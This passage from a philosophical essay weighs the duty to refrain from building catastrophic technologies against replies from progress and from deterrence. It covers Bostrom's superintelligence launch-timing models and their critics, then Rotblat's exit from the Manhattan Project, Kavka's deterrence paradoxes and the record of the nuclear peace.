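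Huw Price, a philosopher who helped run a Cambridge centre for studying existential risk, defends a more modest principle he calls "big bang, low bar", which holds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He grants that this principle could forbid almost everything if people accepted every claim of disaster, and says that in practice we have to rely on experts to judge which claims are credible. He also thinks the mugging is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities experts give there are far from tiny.

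Price's principle mostly concerns when to take a risk seriously, which may only mean paying people to study it. A duty not to build should require a higher chance of catastrophe, because it can mean giving up far more. The physicists of 1942 were right to stop what they were doing and calculate, but it doesn't follow that they should have abandoned the bomb because of Teller's question alone.

### Precaution as law

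Some lawyers think governments already have a duty to act on uncertain risks of extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI. They claim that the precautionary principle, once confined to environmental treaties, is now a general principle of international law. They combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. They conclude that a state may not put off regulating AI until scientists agree on how likely it is to cause human extinction.

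Both steps are open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires, and a government that never accepted it as general law could deny being bound by it. Their claim that experts generally agree the risk is "non-zero" is too weak to support an obligation, since Manson could object that almost any risk is non-zero. Their better evidence is that many leading AI researchers think the danger is real and can explain how it might arise.

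Even if they are right, the obligation to regulate falls on states and not directly on the companies that build AI. A state could meet it by licensing and inspecting those companies without forbidding them to build anything.

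## The reply from progress

According to Premise 5, refraining from building a dangerous technology lowers the danger, and what we lose by refraining is not enough to cancel the duty. Defenders of progress reply that we would lose too much. Some argue that people will die whom the technology would have saved. Others argue that we need new technology to protect us from other dangers, including natural ones. Some economists add that a society that stops growing may get stuck at a stage where it can destroy itself but can't yet afford to be safe. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and they don't all count against the same kind of restraint.

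### The people who die waiting

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps for difficult births. As Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) recount in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Other doctors adopted forceps only after a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723. By contrast, when a Volvo engineer invented the modern seat belt in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free, and the design has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

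The Chamberlens hid the forceps out of self-interest, but the same women would have died if the motive had been caution. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, which is about 62 million a year. If a new technology would prevent 1 percent of these deaths, about 620,000 more people would die for each year it was delayed. But if a year's delay lowered the chance of the technology killing all 8 billion people by one in 10,000, it would save 800,000 lives on average. So knowing that people would die because of a delay isn't enough to decide whether to wait.

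This argument is weak for the hydrogen bomb, the technology that started the debate, because the bomb doesn't cure disease and saves lives, if at all, by deterring war. The argument is much stronger for biotechnology and AI, where the research that might lead to a catastrophe might also lead to cures.

### Knowledge as protection

The physicist David Deutsch thinks people can solve any problem the laws of physics allow them to solve, provided they learn how. "All evils are due to lack of knowledge," he told Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch uses the precautionary principle to argue for innovation. He says we can't be sure that our present knowledge and wealth are enough to deal with unforeseen problems, and that in the past the policy that would have helped was to learn more.

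That is a good argument for learning how to deflect asteroids. It is weaker for technologies that could kill everyone. No earlier civilisation could have ended humanity with one of its inventions, so we can learn little from the past about that kind of mistake. Deutsch grants, in a conversation with the writer Sam Harris in *Finding Our Way*, that nothing guarantees the survival of our species. He claims only that we know in principle how it can survive.

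Ord estimates that natural dangers make up only a tiny part of the existential risk this century. If he is even roughly right, most of the danger that new knowledge could protect us from comes from other things people have made or soon will make. For instance, we may need new vaccines against engineered diseases, but this is a reason to develop the vaccines first, not to develop everything as fast as possible.

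Max More, a philosopher who wants people to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits, turned a similar outlook into a set of rules. *The Proactionary Principle*, which he wrote after a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology, whereas the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle puts it on anyone who wants to introduce one. He also wants decision makers to count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy, to deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and to treat natural and technological risks on the same basis. He says that if people had always followed the precautionary principle, they would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

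More would allow restrictions only when the possible harm is significant in both probability and severity. This amounts to rejecting premise 4. A one in 100,000 chance that an engineered soil bacterium will kill all plants is hardly significant, so under More's rule the company could release the bacterium even if it only made food slightly cheaper. But 80,000 expected deaths is a lot of harm to allow for slightly cheaper food. More's other rules are easier to accept, and they don't always favour builders. If we treat natural and technological risks alike and believe Ord's figures, we should worry far more about the technological ones. Someone who believes Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century could restrict AI without breaking any of More's rules.

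### Why safety beats speed if future people count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) starts with what looks like the most extreme case for haste. Stars are already burning energy that a civilisation spread among them could use to support happy lives. Even if we count only biological humans, with ten billion around each star in our supercluster, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible would therefore seem to have no better cause than speeding up technology.

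Bostrom concludes instead that a utilitarian should always choose safety over speed when they conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing we do is likely to speed up or slow down technology by more than a few decades. One percent of even a billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

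The number is huge only if humanity has a long future. If humanity has only about six centuries left, as Holt's assumption of constant risk implies, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of six years. That is still a long delay by the standards of most technology policy.

Bostrom's argument gives much less support to relinquishment. If people never develop the technology to spread among the stars, they lose nearly all of humanity's possible future, just as they would by dying out. A utilitarian who holds this view could accept a ban lasting thousands of years but not a permanent one.

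Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who hold a person-affecting view would reason differently, because they count only those who exist or will exist whatever we choose. They need humanity to survive, but they also need to live long enough to benefit. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, a calculation Bostrom worked out in 2026.

### The surgery analogy

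*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than Russian roulette, the one critics often use. The patient may die during the operation, but without it will die anyway, probably within months. If the operation succeeds, the patient may have many good years ahead.

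Bostrom argues that everyone alive today is in a similar position, because we are all going to die. He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years. A superintelligence might find ways to reverse ageing and keep everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, about 0.07 percent a year, people would live for about 1,400 years on average.

Let *x* be the chance that launching the superintelligence kills everyone immediately. People who launch it then have a life expectancy of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and people who never launch it have 40. Launching is better if

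(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life. If the yearly chance of death is a constant *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> be the death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching immediately then beats never launching if

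*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub>).

Bostrom also calculates the limits for a much smaller benefit, in which a successful launch adds only 20 years of life. The table gives the highest risk at which launching still raises quality-adjusted life expectancy.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
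|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The arithmetic is correct, and even the lowest figure is far above any risk that earlier sections treated as tolerable. It also directly challenges premise 3, which is only that *ordinary* advantages can't override the duty. Saving nearly everyone alive from death by old age would not be an ordinary advantage.

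But the simple model includes only two choices, launching now or never launching. Anyone who thinks the operation will be safer next year could also choose to wait.

### How long to wait

Suppose research makes a launch safer each year, but about one in 40 people (2.5 percent) dies during each year of waiting and misses the benefits. If the risk that a launch fails starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent. Success becomes 2.5 percent more likely, which almost exactly balances the loss from those deaths.

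In Bostrom's model, people live longest on average if they launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *d*),

where *d* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. For a risk that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives about 19 percent, and a risk that starts at 20 percent falls that far in eight months. The next table shows how the best delay changes with the starting risk and the speed of safety research.

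| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

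(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and research is fairly slow. If research is very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it makes no progress, they gain nothing by waiting.

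These delays are short because the gain from a successful launch is so large. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the best wait under the same formula would be about eleven years, not eight months, for people facing a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year.

Discounting, which means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes, also lengthens the delays. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy is worth only about 33 years of life now, and 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent, or to about 72 percent if life after the launch would be twice as good. With a starting risk of 50 percent and research that cuts it by 1 percent a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years.

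People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Allowing for this makes the best delays somewhat longer but doesn't change the general pattern.

Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time before anyone can build a superintelligence from the time after. Researchers can learn most about a system's safety once they have the system to study, so he expects the risk to fall fastest in the first months after that. In one of his scenarios, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth a year for five years, until the system is ready. Researchers then make rapid progress that soon slows, and the best pause before launching is about 1.3 years. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If people can test the system during the pause, they should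 launch early if it keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance.

### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It counts only people who already exist, and he leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. It also assumes that one person could set the launch date, although in practice nobody controls it.

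In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks these caveats aren't good enough. He calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom tell critics that the reckless recommendations aren't his own. Häggström dreads the paper reaching policymakers. Bostrom had answered a similar complaint on the forum, where he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view. He admitted that people might quote the paper misleadingly.

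Philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't hold, and reasonably so. The surgery analogy is harder to defend, because Bostrom presents it as the right way to think about superintelligence, not just as the right way for people who hold one moral view. A patient's death in surgery leaves other people alive, but a failed launch would kill everyone else too and prevent future generations from existing.

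One commenter on the forum version argued that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have gambled everything on any slim chance of living for ever, and we would probably not be here. Another recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait eleven years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19. They could still expect to live for about a thousand years.

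Giving future generations full weight changes the answer even more, which shows how heavily it depends on premise 2. Delay is then worthwhile as long as each extra year reduces the risk of the launch by more than the chance that something else ends humanity in that year. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, slightly more than Ord's estimates imply for all dangers except AI, people should wait about 29 years, until the risk of a launch is below 1 percent. On Bostrom's assumptions about death rates, roughly half of the people alive today would die in the meantime.

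Häggström also says that Bostrom's calculation ignores what living people want. If you asked ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, he thinks they wouldn't say 95 percent, or even 1 percent, but would think the question was crazy. Bostrom replied to a similar point on the forum. Some people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and others an earlier one for their ageing parents, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. He adds, correctly, that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future, but people can care less about future people and still care about them. Almost any politician would be horrified to learn that no more children would ever be born, even if everyone alive could expect a long and happy life.

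Häggström's most important objection concerns consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, but Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss asking for it. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. On the forum, Bostrom answered that we can work out the consequences of a choice regardless of who makes it, just as an analysis of the odds can help a patient decide. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give any company or government permission to act on the result. Bostrom's own findings also make permission harder to get, because he argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

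The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the longer life, but inventors don't always share, as the Chamberlens showed with their forceps. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and Bostrom's formula would allow a risk of only about one in 78,000. If 1 percent of people got the longer life, the formula would allow a risk of 25 percent, even though the other 99 percent would be risking their lives for nothing. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and people may benefit more than others, but he treats the question as outside the paper's scope. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology. If they are right, a launch that helped only a few people would be unjust even if it were safe.

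A last objection is about the test's use of averages. Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the share of people who die. One commenter pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people would then pass the simple test, as long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the test shows only whether life expectancy rises, not whether the risk is acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance. I think Bostrom concedes a lot here, because if a gain in life expectancy doesn't make a risk acceptable, people who want to launch need another argument for accepting it.

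### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies when a society should keep using AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction. The answer depends heavily on diminishing marginal utility, which means that the richer people are, the less they gain from more wealth.

In a simple version of the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. People can stop using it at any time and keep what they have gained, but they then grow no richer. A 1 percent rise in consumption makes life better by one unit, and life is now worth 600 units. In the first year, people gain about ten units from growth and lose an average of six from the risk, so they keep using AI. They should stop when life is worth 1,000 units, because the average loss from the risk then reaches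 ten units a year, which equals the gain from growth.

If every further 1 percent rise in consumption also adds one unit, this takes 40 years. Over that time, people become about 50 times as rich and accept a one in three chance of extinction.

Now suppose that marginal utility falls faster, so that once consumption has doubled, the next 1 percent rise adds only half a unit. Life can then never be worth more than 700 units, however rich people become. They should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of just over 4 percent. The two cases differ only in how much rich people enjoy becoming richer, which economists can't measure with much confidence for people 50 times as rich as we are.

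According to Bostrom's summary, Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also reduces death rates. Extra years of life don't lose their value because people are rich. By Bostrom's formula, a technology that halved the death rate would be worth a risk of up to 50 percent to someone who cared only about living longer. The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on medical benefits than on economic ones.

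Unlike the results of Bostrom's timing models, this model's result changes little if we count future generations, because they would enjoy the extra wealth too. But the model assumes that the economy stops growing if people stop using AI. With ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, people would be 50 times as rich in about 200 years without taking the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to include growth without AI and the safety that people might gain by pausing. In 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and the new results include cases in which a pause is best.

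### Could faster growth be safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell, gives even people who care only about humanity's survival a reason to favour faster growth. As Bostrom summarises the 2020 paper, we may be living in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. As people get richer, another car adds less to their lives, but staying alive matters as much as ever, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth would then shorten the dangerous period.

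To see how faster growth could lower the total risk, suppose the chance of extinction is 0.2 percent a year and will fall to zero once people are rich enough, which will take 100 years. Humanity then has an 82 percent chance of surviving those years. If growth were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 50 years and the chance of survival would be 90 percent. Even if the faster growth raised the yearly risk to 0.3 percent, the chance of survival would be 86 percent. But if growth stopped and the yearly risk stayed at 0.2 percent, humanity would have only an even chance of lasting another 350 years.

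The result assumes that danger comes mainly from the time people spend at a given level of technology. That is reasonable for nuclear arsenals, which could go off in any year. It is less reasonable if the danger comes from each new discovery. Doubling the speed of growth would then double the number of dangerous discoveries each year, and the chance of getting through would still be 82 percent. If people also had less time to learn how to handle each discovery, that chance would be lower.

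The argument also works only if rich societies spend money on safety and that spending makes them safer. We saw that the astronomical value of reducing risk depends on a similar forecast, that humanity will one day become safe and stay safe. The forecast is no better established here, where it is used to argue for going faster.

Even if this argument against halting growth is right, it doesn't apply to giving up a single technology. A society that already has hydrogen bombs can't make itself safe by stopping all other development. But if nobody has yet built an engineered virus that could kill everyone, that virus adds nothing to the yearly risk, and people can go on getting richer without it.

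### Giving up and waiting

These arguments are strongest against relinquishing technology in general. Ord's upper limit for the natural risk of extinction is one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, people who gave up every means of protecting themselves would have a 63 percent chance of dying out within a million years. Delaying that protection by a century would add a risk of at most one in 10,000.

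Whether it is wrong to relinquish a single technology depends on what else could do the same job. If superintelligence is the only way to cure ageing, a permanent ban would condemn everyone it might have saved to die of old age. If ordinary medical research could also find a cure, but more slowly, the ban would lead to far fewer deaths. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing from another source could make it worth postponing superintelligence for much longer. The reply from progress barely applies to technologies that offer no great benefit, such as a deadlier virus strain that nobody needs for a vaccine.

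The reply is much weaker as an argument against delay. Anyone who gives real weight to future generations should accept long delays that make a technology safer. People who count only the living should often accept delays too, though usually shorter ones. They have a strong reason to hurry only if the technology would make life enormously longer or better, most people would benefit, and waiting would do little to reduce the danger.

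Defenders of progress can still worry that a delay will never end. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium might become a permanent ban, because on any given day it is tempting to put off a frightening launch until tomorrow. That is a reason to decide in advance what would end the delay, such as passing a particular set of safety tests. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), the revised version of More's rules, includes a sensible precaution of this kind, under which decision makers who restrict a technology set a trigger for reviewing the decision once conditions may have changed.

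## The reply from deterrence

People who build weapons to deter an enemy reject premise 5 for another reason. They say that refraining makes the danger worse, because an enemy with a terrible weapon can use it freely against a country that has none. On this view a government may, and perhaps must, build such a weapon to prevent anyone from using one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat started work on the atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one, and he left when he learned that Germany had given up the effort.

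### Why Rotblat joined and why he left

Early in 1939 Rotblat was working in Warsaw when he saw that splitting uranium might make a bomb possible. He moved to Liverpool that spring to work under James Chadwick. He agonised for months over whether to do anything about the idea, as he told the historian Martin Sherwin in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989. In August he showed his rough calculations to his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found no mistakes in them but said that he would not do such work himself. Rotblat got back to Liverpool two days before the war began. After Germany had overrun Poland, he went to Chadwick and proposed research on a bomb. *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), a biography, says he reasoned that if Hitler might get the bomb, the Allies could stop him from using it only by having one too, and that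 they would then not have to use theirs.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and soon had doubts. He could not see how Germany would match the money and labour the Americans were putting into the bomb. In March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Rotblat that an arms race might follow the war. In October Chadwick passed on intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and on Christmas Eve Rotblat sailed for Britain.

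His justification for building a bomb held only while Germany might be building one, so it lapsed when that threat ended. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason, but almost none of them left. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, lists the reasons they gave him for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He says most scientists had no moral scruples about the project and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

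Many of them also did not know what Chadwick had told him. Sherwin was surprised to hear that anyone at Los Alamos had the news by October, and The New York Review of Books reports that security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was going. But the scientists carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested the bomb in July. By then they had other reasons to finish it. This is a serious practical weakness in Rotblat's justification, which restrains people only if they stop when the original threat ends. People running a large project can usually find a new enemy before then. The makers of a weapon also lose control over its later uses, as Forge argues about weapons research in general.

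According to *Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat decided after the war that his reasoning had been wrong from the start. He came to believe that Hitler would have used a bomb whatever the consequences, so an Allied bomb would not have deterred him. Deterrence works only on people who care about what they stand to lose. Yet forty years later Rotblat was not sure he would act differently in the same situation, because he had never been an absolute pacifist.

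### Kavka's paradoxes

Rotblat hoped that nobody would use the bomb. But a threat deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it, and the surest way to make a threat believable is to mean it. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its enemy has spies and would probably see through a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody.

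Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. A defender is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. It probably has to intend to harm innocent people, should the attack happen, in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack.
2. This intention would very probably prevent the attack.
3. The attack and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the attack, or less.
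4. If the attack happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

He then assumes that when a great many lives are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results, at least if this prevents a grave injustice and carries only a small risk of their doing something inherently evil. By that standard, the defender should form the intention to retaliate. But under the fourth condition, retaliating would be wrong. So it can be right to intend something that would be wrong to do.

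Nearly every moral philosopher has assumed the opposite. Someone who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is almost as bad as a murderer, even if the neighbour never does. Kavka replies that deterrent intentions are unusual. Unlike the would-be murderer, who wants to kill, the defender hopes never to act on his intention. It matters mainly because of its effect on the enemy, whereas most intentions matter only because they lead to actions.

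To see how much depends on the third condition, suppose an unarmed country faces a 10 percent chance of an attack that would kill 50 million people, or 5 million expected deaths. If the country arms itself and threatens to kill 50 million in return, the chance of an attack falls to 0.5 percent. Expected deaths then fall to 500,000, counting both sides, so the threat looks clearly right.

Now suppose attack and retaliation together would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, perhaps through a nuclear winter. If humanity would otherwise last six centuries, with 60 billion lives still to come, the expected loss from making the threat is about 4 million lives, which is still slightly better than being unarmed. If humanity would last a million years, with 100 trillion lives to come, the expected loss is about 5 billion. The retaliation would then do far more harm than the attack, so the third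 condition fails and Kavka's argument no longer supports the threat. His own example includes the possibility that fallout from the retaliation would destroy the human race. Anyone who accepts premise 2 therefore has a reason to reject threats that could end humanity's future, even if smaller threats are justified.

### Who could carry out the threat?

Kavka found two more paradoxes. The first is that good people are sometimes unable to do the right thing because they are good. Unlike a vengeful person, a rational and good person cannot form the intention to retaliate, because you can't sincerely intend to do something when you know you will have conclusive reasons not to do it. The second is that if no machine or vengeful officer is available to make the threat for them, it may be right for good people to corrupt themselves, for instance through re-education that makes them care more about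 revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka suspects that we would most admire someone who sincerely tried to become this wicked and failed.

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to escape the paradox in 1984 by arguing that if it is rational to adopt an intention, it is also rational to act on it. Retaliation could then be rational even though it achieved nothing. The American philosopher David Lewis thought this was a mistake, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different actions, so one can be right and the other wrong (Lewis 1984, *Devil's bargains and the real world*).

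Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew much of his defence. He observes that when a threat fails, the person who made it learns that making it was a mistake, though carrying it out may still make sense as part of a policy. A firm that always retaliates when rivals cut prices may lose money on one occasion and gain overall. But no policy can be worth having if a single failure brings complete disaster on the person who adopted it. Gauthier concludes that a rational person "cannot sincerely and wittingly issue an apocalyptic threat." If the research on nuclear winter is right, a threat of massive nuclear retaliation is such a threat.

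Lewis argued instead that real nuclear deterrence is not paradoxical. A president whose country had just suffered a nuclear attack would not know how many people were still alive, how many missiles the enemy had left or whether a limited reply might stop the war. Retaliation might be useless, but nobody could be sure. So the president and the missile crews can intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right at the time. Lewis thought that intention was frightening enough to deter anyone, because the enemy can't be certain that angry people will be so restrained.

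Lewis's solution is attractive because it allows deterrence without requiring anyone to intend a massacre. But it depends on intentions that citizens cannot check. Lewis acknowledged that the United States had plans for "massive attack options" and could only hope that nobody meant to follow them.

### Is the intention itself wrong?

The Catholic philosophers Finnis, Boyle and Grisez, in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), argue that it is always wrong to kill innocent people intentionally, and therefore wrong to intend to do so even conditionally. They think Western governments had this conditional intention. According to The New York Review of Books, they describe the policy as "city swapping", in which Moscow is a hostage for New York and Kiev for Chicago, with total retaliation as the last resort.

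They also reject bluffing. Even if a president privately resolved never to fire, the crews of missile submarines could not all know this. The crews have to be ready to obey, so the policy needs many people who really intend to kill the innocent.

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez want the West to give up its nuclear deterrent even if the Soviet Union does not, even though they expect this to leave Western countries open to Soviet pressure or even Soviet rule. Johnson, in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, calls their book compelling but wrong. He objects that it confuses a principle that people developed over time for prudential reasons with an absolute commandment not to kill the innocent. Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, agrees that killing the innocent is evil, but thinks a country may have to do it when a regime like Hitler's threatens to destroy civilised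 life.

Critics can oppose deterrence without relying on the absolute rule. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, the philosopher McMahan rejects the argument from wrongful intention but believes there are other strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence. One may be that it is too dangerous. If the threat carries even a small chance of ending humanity's future, making it can be wrong regardless of intent.

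### Catholic teaching since 1983

The Catholic Church has moved towards the position of Finnis, Boyle and Grisez. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council condemned the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities, but it did not ban the weapons. Pope John Paul II told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence might still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. The US bishops agreed a year later in their pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace*, accepting deterrence only if the country kept no more weapons than it needed to deter an attack, did not seek superiority, and judged each new weapon by whether it made disarmament more or less likely. They also said that nobody may intend to use nuclear weapons indiscriminately or disproportionately, even as part of a deterrence strategy.

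The bishops' acceptance of deterrence could expire, just as Rotblat's justification did. If deterrence is tolerable only on the way to disarmament, it stops being tolerable when governments make clear they plan to keep their weapons for good. In 2017 Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as the threat to use them, and in Hiroshima two years later he called possession immoral.

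The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges nuclear disarmament in new book* reports that his successor, Leo XIV, says in a foreword published in July 2026 that true peace comes through disarmament rather than nuclear deterrence. ICN's *Pope appeals for an end to wars and the arms race* reports that on 25 November he again called for an end to the arms race and said there was "no room for resignation". Leo's claim about what brings peace is partly factual, whereas Francis's condemnation is a moral judgment that a believer could accept whatever history shows.

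### Have nuclear weapons kept the peace?

Since 1945 the United States has not fought an open war with the Soviet Union or Russia, and Europe's major powers have not fought one another. Many people credit nuclear weapons for this. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whom *Perfect Deterrence Theory* quotes, argued that as the expected losses from war rise, the probability of war between nuclear rivals "approaches zero". No leader could hope to gain anything worth the loss of a capital city. Several crises fit this account. In 1962, for example, Kennedy and Khrushchev both backed away from war over Cuba, though that crisis was itself about nuclear missiles.

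The political scientist John Mueller doubted this in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988). He argued that the memory of the Second World War was enough to deter anyone who might start a third. The victors were fairly content with what they had, and Soviet leaders expected communism to spread through revolutions rather than a direct attack on the West. Mueller compared nuclear war to a jump from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to a jump from the fifth floor. The higher jump is more horrifying, but people who enjoy their lives do not choose either.

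The obvious objection is that memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller's best answer is that most European leaders in 1939 did dread another war, and it took someone as reckless as Hitler to start one. But a theory of peace is not very reassuring if it fails when one reckless person takes power. Deterrence can fail in the same way, as Rotblat realised.

Nuclear weapons have not prevented all attacks on the countries that have them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when it was widely believed to have the bomb, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and exchanged missile strikes in May 2025. The attackers in these wars never threatened a nuclear power's survival for long, so deterrence may have kept the wars small. Deterrence may also have encouraged attacks, if leaders thought their own bombs would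 protect them from a serious reply.

Scholars disagree even about whether war has declined. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that it has, though he did not think nuclear weapons were the main reason. In 2018 Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested the claim against 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The largest wars are so rare, and kill so many more people than typical ones, that a few quiet decades are not unusual even if nothing has changed. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out statistically from the earlier pattern. The record is therefore still too short to settle whether Pinker is right. Meanwhile, the world has not become peaceful. In his foreword, as printed in El Pregonero's *Papa León XIV* (2026), Leo counts 103 states that are involved in a war in some way.

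### How safe would deterrence have to be?

Even if nuclear weapons prevent large wars, they could still do more harm than good if the wars they fail to prevent are much worse. The Quillette essay *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* notes that about 15 million people died in the First World War and 40 to 50 million in the Second, and suggests that a third world war without nuclear weapons might kill more than 90 million. It concludes that abolishing nuclear weapons would be catastrophic.

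Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, about 56 times the essay's figure of 90 million. If a world without nuclear weapons had a 90-million-death war every 50 years on average, it would have 1.8 million expected deaths a year. Even if nuclear weapons prevented every one of those wars, they would lower expected deaths only if the chance of a five-billion-death war were below about one in 2,800 a year, or 0.036 percent. The limit would be higher for smaller nuclear wars, which would kill fewer people, and far lower for anyone who also counts the loss of humanity's future.

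Nobody knows whether the risk is that low. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but that is much weaker evidence of a low risk than it sounds. If the chance of nuclear war is a constant *p* a year, the probability of 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>81</sup>.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
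|---|---|---|
| 0.036% | 97% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

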